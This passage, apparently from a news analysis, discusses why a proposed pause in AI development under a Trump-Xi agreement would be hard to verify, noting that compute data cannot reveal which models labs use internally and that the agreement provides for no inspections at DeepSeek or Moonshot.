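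The proposed wait would be even harder to verify. Chip counts and power readings can show that a data centre is busy, but not which model a laboratory is using for its research. Only someone with access to the laboratory's internal systems could check that, as Anthropic's embedded evaluators are meant to do. An agreement with China on those terms would need similar evaluators inside DeepSeek and Moonshot, but nothing Trump and Xi put in writing in September provides for any inspections.
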